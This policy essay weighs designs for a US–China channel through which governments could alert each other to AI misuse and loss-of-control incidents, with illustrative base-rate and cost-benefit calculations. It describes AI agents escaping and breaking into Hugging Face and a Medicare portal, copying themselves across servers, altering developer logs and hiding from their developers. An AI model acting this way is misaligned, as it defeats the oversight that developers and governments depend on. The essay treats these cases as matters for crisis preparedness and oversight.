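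Interpol, which links the world's police forces, has had this problem for years. Some governments used its "red notices", requests to locate and arrest a suspect, to chase dissidents and business rivals abroad. In 2016 Interpol set up a team to review the notices, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it stopped Russia from sending wanted-person alerts directly to other countries' police. Interpol has time to check a notice before passing it on, but the check on an AI alert would have to come afterwards, by comparing old alerts with what happened and asking the sender to explain any that proved unfounded.

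## Whether one channel can serve both kinds of event

On paper, the US–China channel is a single line for all kinds of serious AI incidents. In May, when the two governments were still considering talks, press reports already described the talks as covering both loss of control and misuse by groups outside government, according to OECD's summary in *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026). Whether one line is a good idea depends on how much the two kinds of event have in common for the people who send and receive the alerts.

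| What the channel needs | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| First observer | Developer, victim, police or an intelligence service | Usually the developer, sometimes a puzzled victim |
| Evidence | Accounts, payments, traces on victims' machines | The developer's logs, which the system may have altered |
| Speed | Minutes to weeks | Minutes to weeks |
| Secrecy | From the attacker, who reads the news | From the system, if it can read the message, and from rivals curious about the model |
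| Right recipient | Cyber agency, police, owner of the target | The same, plus someone who can order a shutdown |
| Is the sender a suspect? | Sometimes, if the attacker may work for a state | Nearly always, because the sender's own company built the system |

Speed does not distinguish misuse from loss of control. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* notes that a malfunction or a coordinated attack could spread across networks in minutes, and that the first signs may not show which it is. Hugging Face treated OpenAI's escaped agents as a cyberattack. CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to contain the attack because the guardrails on American closed models were too strict for this.

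The last row of the table matters more. A government that reports a gang of hackers is reporting someone else's crime. If it reports that an American or Chinese AI agent has escaped, the recipient has to decide whether to believe it. An engineer can judge a log file but can't tell from it whether a foreign government is being honest.

### One line with one threshold

The simplest design treats every event alike. In an example from the policy memo *Incident reporting*, governments would report an AI incident within 48 hours if it killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour.

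The best argument for this design is that nobody has to know the cause of an event to report it. Officials who can't tell whether a hacker or a runaway AI agent is inside a water company's network can still count the hours of disruption. The design also leaves a reluctant government less room to argue that an event belongs in some other category.

But a threshold based on harm would trigger alerts for the wrong events. Governments would alert each other when a firm lost $250,000 to a cloned voice, but not when an AI agent copied itself to servers in three countries without hurting anyone. Lowering the threshold enough to include the agent would bring in many more fraud cases. The memo also counts its 48-hour deadline from the incident. OpenAI missed that deadline by weeks in the Medicare case because it hadn't noticed the break-in.

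### One line with a shared core

A second design uses one set of contact points, one secure link and one opening message for both kinds of event, but gives each its own triggers and follow-up questions. The triggers for misuse would mostly be based on harm, and those for loss of control on precursors.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, comes close to this. They propose one channel for both misuse and loss of control, with three tiers that set when and how the governments use it. Routine exchanges would keep it "warm" between emergencies. For the United States, they suggest the State Department, which already runs the nuclear centre, with support from the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration,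 the main AI regulator. Each country would have both diplomats and technical staff on the channel.

They deal with the suspicious sender by excluding attacks that a government clearly attributes to a state. That avoids the worst conversations, but it would also have excluded the Claude Code espionage campaign, whose hackers probably had links to China. The exclusion works less well early on, before anyone has attributed the attack.

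Godek and Elmgren propose a similar structure for a standing dialogue, with a coordinating group above separate subgroups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), also wants designated contacts and agreed ways to classify incidents. Sun thinks the US and China need only accept that they share vulnerabilities, and don't have to trust each other first.

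The separate triggers for loss of control could be graded, for example on the five-level warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, level 4 includes evidence that a system is strategically hiding what it does, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The scale was built to track a trend, so it is a poor trigger by itself. One escaped agent might count as an isolated incident at level 2, but neighbouring countries would still want to know about it.

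With a shared core, a duty officer can send the first message without knowing the cause and sort the event later, but this adds complexity. Two governments that haven't yet agreed on a single threshold would have to negotiate several, and a tired official could still put an event in the wrong category.

### Two lines

The third design assigns misuse incidents to technical teams and loss-of-control incidents to senior officials, and different people defend each half. MacCarthy and Schonander want governments' technical experts to handle exchanges about misuse and safety incidents. In their later Brookings article, they propose limiting the US–China talks to matters such as cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, and excluding export controls.

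Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argues for a channel between leaders. In Ruhl's scenario, China learns that an AI system at a leading laboratory in a third country is amassing resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might have "only minutes" to act together. A duty engineer could not agree to joint action on a country's behalf. The Center for American Progress similarly wants an "AI red phone", and its main worry is loss of control.

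There is also a good political argument for splitting the lines. On a shared line, senior officials would soon tire of hearing about fraud gangs. And if a dispute over Taiwan froze the leaders' line, the technical teams could perhaps keep exchanging criminals' names on their own.

Having two separate lines fails at the start of an incident, when the sender has to pick a line before knowing what has happened. It also relies on the kind of call that has gone worst between the United States and China. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The defence ministries' line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Chatham House considers it essential that crisis channels connect technical experts with policymakers, which two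 separate lines would make harder.

A line reserved for loss of control also needs both governments to take loss of control seriously. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, recalled that Chinese officials saw American talk of misalignment "as a bit abstract" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). China's position seems to have shifted since. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) cites tests for extreme risks at Shanghai AI Lab as a sign that the concern is "no longer one-sided". After six days in China in April, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren were convinced that there was a basis for structured talks on loss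 of control (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026).

American officials may now have the narrower interest. Before the September talks, Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke mostly of keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. The Center for American Progress suspects that Beijing worries most about an uncontrollable model from an American laboratory. If so, China would want loss-of-control alerts and the United States would want misuse alerts. That is a reason to use one channel for both, since each side would staff it for the alerts it hopes to receive.

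### How many alerts would be real

Part of the choice between designs is a question of arithmetic. Suppose *r* real events happen each year, the senders catch a fraction *s* of them, and they also send *f* false alerts. The share of alerts that are real is

r × s / (r × s + f)

The numbers below are illustrative, as nobody knows the true ones. They are based on the assumption that senders catch 90% of real events and send ten false alerts a year for each kind of event.

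| Alerts | Real events a year | Real alerts a year | False alerts a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 20 | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| Loss of control, easy alignment | 0.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.9% |
| Loss of control, hard alignment | 5 | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| Both on one line, easy alignment | 20.1 | 18.09 | 20 | 47% |
| Both on one line, hard alignment | 25 | 22.5 | 20 | 53% |

If alignment is easy, a line used only for loss of control would carry one real alert every 11 years and about 110 false ones in between. Its staff would reasonably come to expect every alert to be false. A combined line would carry an alert roughly every ten days, and almost half would be real. Its officers would know the forms, recognize their counterparts' voices, and have seen alerts lead to arrests.

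The same traffic can bury the most important alert. On the combined line, the one real loss-of-control alert would arrive among more than 400 others, and an officer who has spent a decade forwarding fraud and malware reports may well send it to the fraud desk.

A priority label within the channel would help. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes adapting CRITIC for reports of dangerous AI capabilities inside the United States. American agencies have used CRITIC since 1959 to get urgent national security warnings to top officials, including the president. Two governments could agree on a similar label, but it would have to be used rarely. If a short list of triggers cut false loss-of-control alerts from ten a year to one and still caught nine in ten real events, about 8% of the alerts would be real even if alignment is easy. A stricter list would probably miss more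 real events.

### When an alert deserves a response

A 0.9% chance sounds like a reason to ignore an alert, but that depends on what the response costs. A government should act when

chance the alert is real > cost of responding ÷ harm avoided

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a prompt response to a real loss-of-control event would avoid $1 billion of harm.

| Response | Cost | Chance needed | Alert that is 0.9% likely to be real | Alert that is 31% likely |
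|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a few machines and change passwords | $1 million | 0.1% | Do it | Do it |
| Disconnect a data centre | $50 million | 5% | Wait | Do it |
| Shut down a regional power grid | $500 million | 50% | Wait | Wait |

So the less disruptive, reversible steps are worth taking even if alignment is easy and nearly every alert is false. More disruptive steps need more evidence, which a follow-up call can supply. For example, the officer could ask the developer a question that nine out of ten real alerts would pass, but only one in ten false alerts. A pass would raise the probability that an alert is real from 0.9% to about 7%, enough to justify disconnecting the data centre, or from 31% to 80%, enough to justify shutting down the grid.

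The rule also shows the problem with a single undivided category. Under easy alignment, 47% of the combined line's alerts are real, and an officer who knew only that figure would disconnect a data centre over a loss-of-control alert that is real less than 1% of the time. Under hard alignment, the combined figure of 53% would justify shutting down a power grid over an alert that is only 31% likely to be real. The combined figures help morale but lead to bad decisions. This is the main reason to prefer the shared core to a single threshold, since it keeps staff busy on one line and uses separate labels to show how likely each kind of alert is to be real.

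### What each camp would change

Some people think the loss-of-control half of the channel is a waste of effort. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, disagrees sharply. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to labeling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority.

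Several brief losses of control had happened by the end of summer 2026, so the word "speculative" in Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay now fits only lasting ones. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that national threat assessments include the risk even though the science remains uncertain.

If the two camps had to design the line, they would disagree about how to run it.

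| | Expects easy alignment | Expects hard alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Cyber and police officers, with a model specialist on call | A model specialist on every shift |
| Triggers | Harm from misuse, plus stolen weights and a model nobody can stop | The same, plus any serious case of a model deceiving its developer |
| Rank of recipient | Head of the national cyber agency | The same, plus a minister who can order a shutdown at night |
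| Drills | Mostly attacks by people | Mostly escapes, including one where the logs are false |

Neither camp would have much reason to remove the rest, because both need an office that answers at any hour, a short first message, updates, a way to cancel a false alarm, and developers who tell their own governments what happened.

In 2025 the two camps, the AI 2027 forecasters and Narayanan and Kapoor, set out their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment is unsolved for current systems, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that news of safety incidents needs to get out of the companies quickly. They called transparency beneficial "in a variety of worldviews". The essay is about what companies should tell the public and doesn't discuss alerts between governments, but a government has to learn of an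 incident before it can notify others.

If alignment is easy, the channel is perhaps only just worth having among allies. Their police and computer emergency teams already talk, so a good form for reporting AI incidents would be a modest improvement. The case is much stronger between the United States and China, because China is outside the Budapest Convention and its network of police contacts. Most of the value there would come from reporting ordinary misuse. As alignment gets harder, more of the value comes from reporting loss of control.

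Nobody knows where on that scale the world is, and a government can change the staffing and triggers later without building a new line. Governments prepare for terrorism and pandemics this way, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on both fields to plan for loss of control despite uncertainty about the threat's nature and timing. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, similarly treats the uncertainty as a reason to improve policymakers' awareness and ability to respond quickly.

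### Would the alert come too late?

If alignment is hard, a capable system that escapes may copy itself widely before any country notifies another. On this view, the channel would help only with events that countries could have handled without it.

That is too pessimistic about the early cases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal could not withstand a determined response, and weaker systems will presumably keep failing before stronger ones do. Warnings can be worth sending even if the response usually fails. If a response to a real alert works only one time in 50, the average harm avoided falls from $1 billion to $20 million, and isolating the machines is worthwhile if the alert has at least a 5% chance of being real. An alert with a 31% chance easily meets that threshold, but it no longer justifies the more expensive steps in the table.

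Concealment is a bigger problem than speed. In the calculation, senders catch 90% of real events, but they may catch only 10% if a system hides from its developer. With five real events a year, the line would then carry one real alert every two years, 4.8% of loss-of-control alerts would be real, and nine in ten real events would go unreported. If the response also works only one time in 50, even isolating the machines narrowly fails the test unless the harm at stake is well above $1 billion, which it might be if alignment is hard.

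If 5% of the alarms on the line are real, its record looks much more like the easy world than the hard one. Officials shouldn't take that as evidence that alignment is going well, because the record leaves out whatever the line misses. To find out how much that is, they would need searches of old logs like the one that turned up the Medicare break-in.

### False comfort

The other objection is that leaders will announce a hotline and consider the matter dealt with. There is some evidence for this. When Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system in September, Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that month Bessent had ruled out a pause in AI development because "the Chinese won't pause".

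Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed system was easily achievable as a confidence-building measure, but questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively. Harjani thought it would change little about the competition and noted that it left out the companies. Asia Society warns that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up, leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process".

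All of this is a good argument against relying on a channel alone. An alert cannot replace measures that make incidents less likely. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends one such measure, stronger protection of model weights. The argument against having a channel at all is weaker, because it requires showing that governments would adopt tighter limits if they had no hotline to point to. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. The hotline didn't cause the treaty, but it evidently didn't stop them from agreeing to limits on testing.

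The Center for American Progress lists five steps, with the red phone first and a joint definition of the "genuine security threat" that would require both countries to slow down second. Alerts could help with that definition, since officials who had handled a dozen real cases together would have concrete examples to debate.

Governments could also guard against false comfort by publishing a yearly count of alerts sent, cancelled and confirmed, without any details. On the illustrative figures, a combined line should carry about 38 alerts a year. If the published count were zero, legislators and journalists would know within a year that the line wasn't working, rather than finding out when a system escaped.
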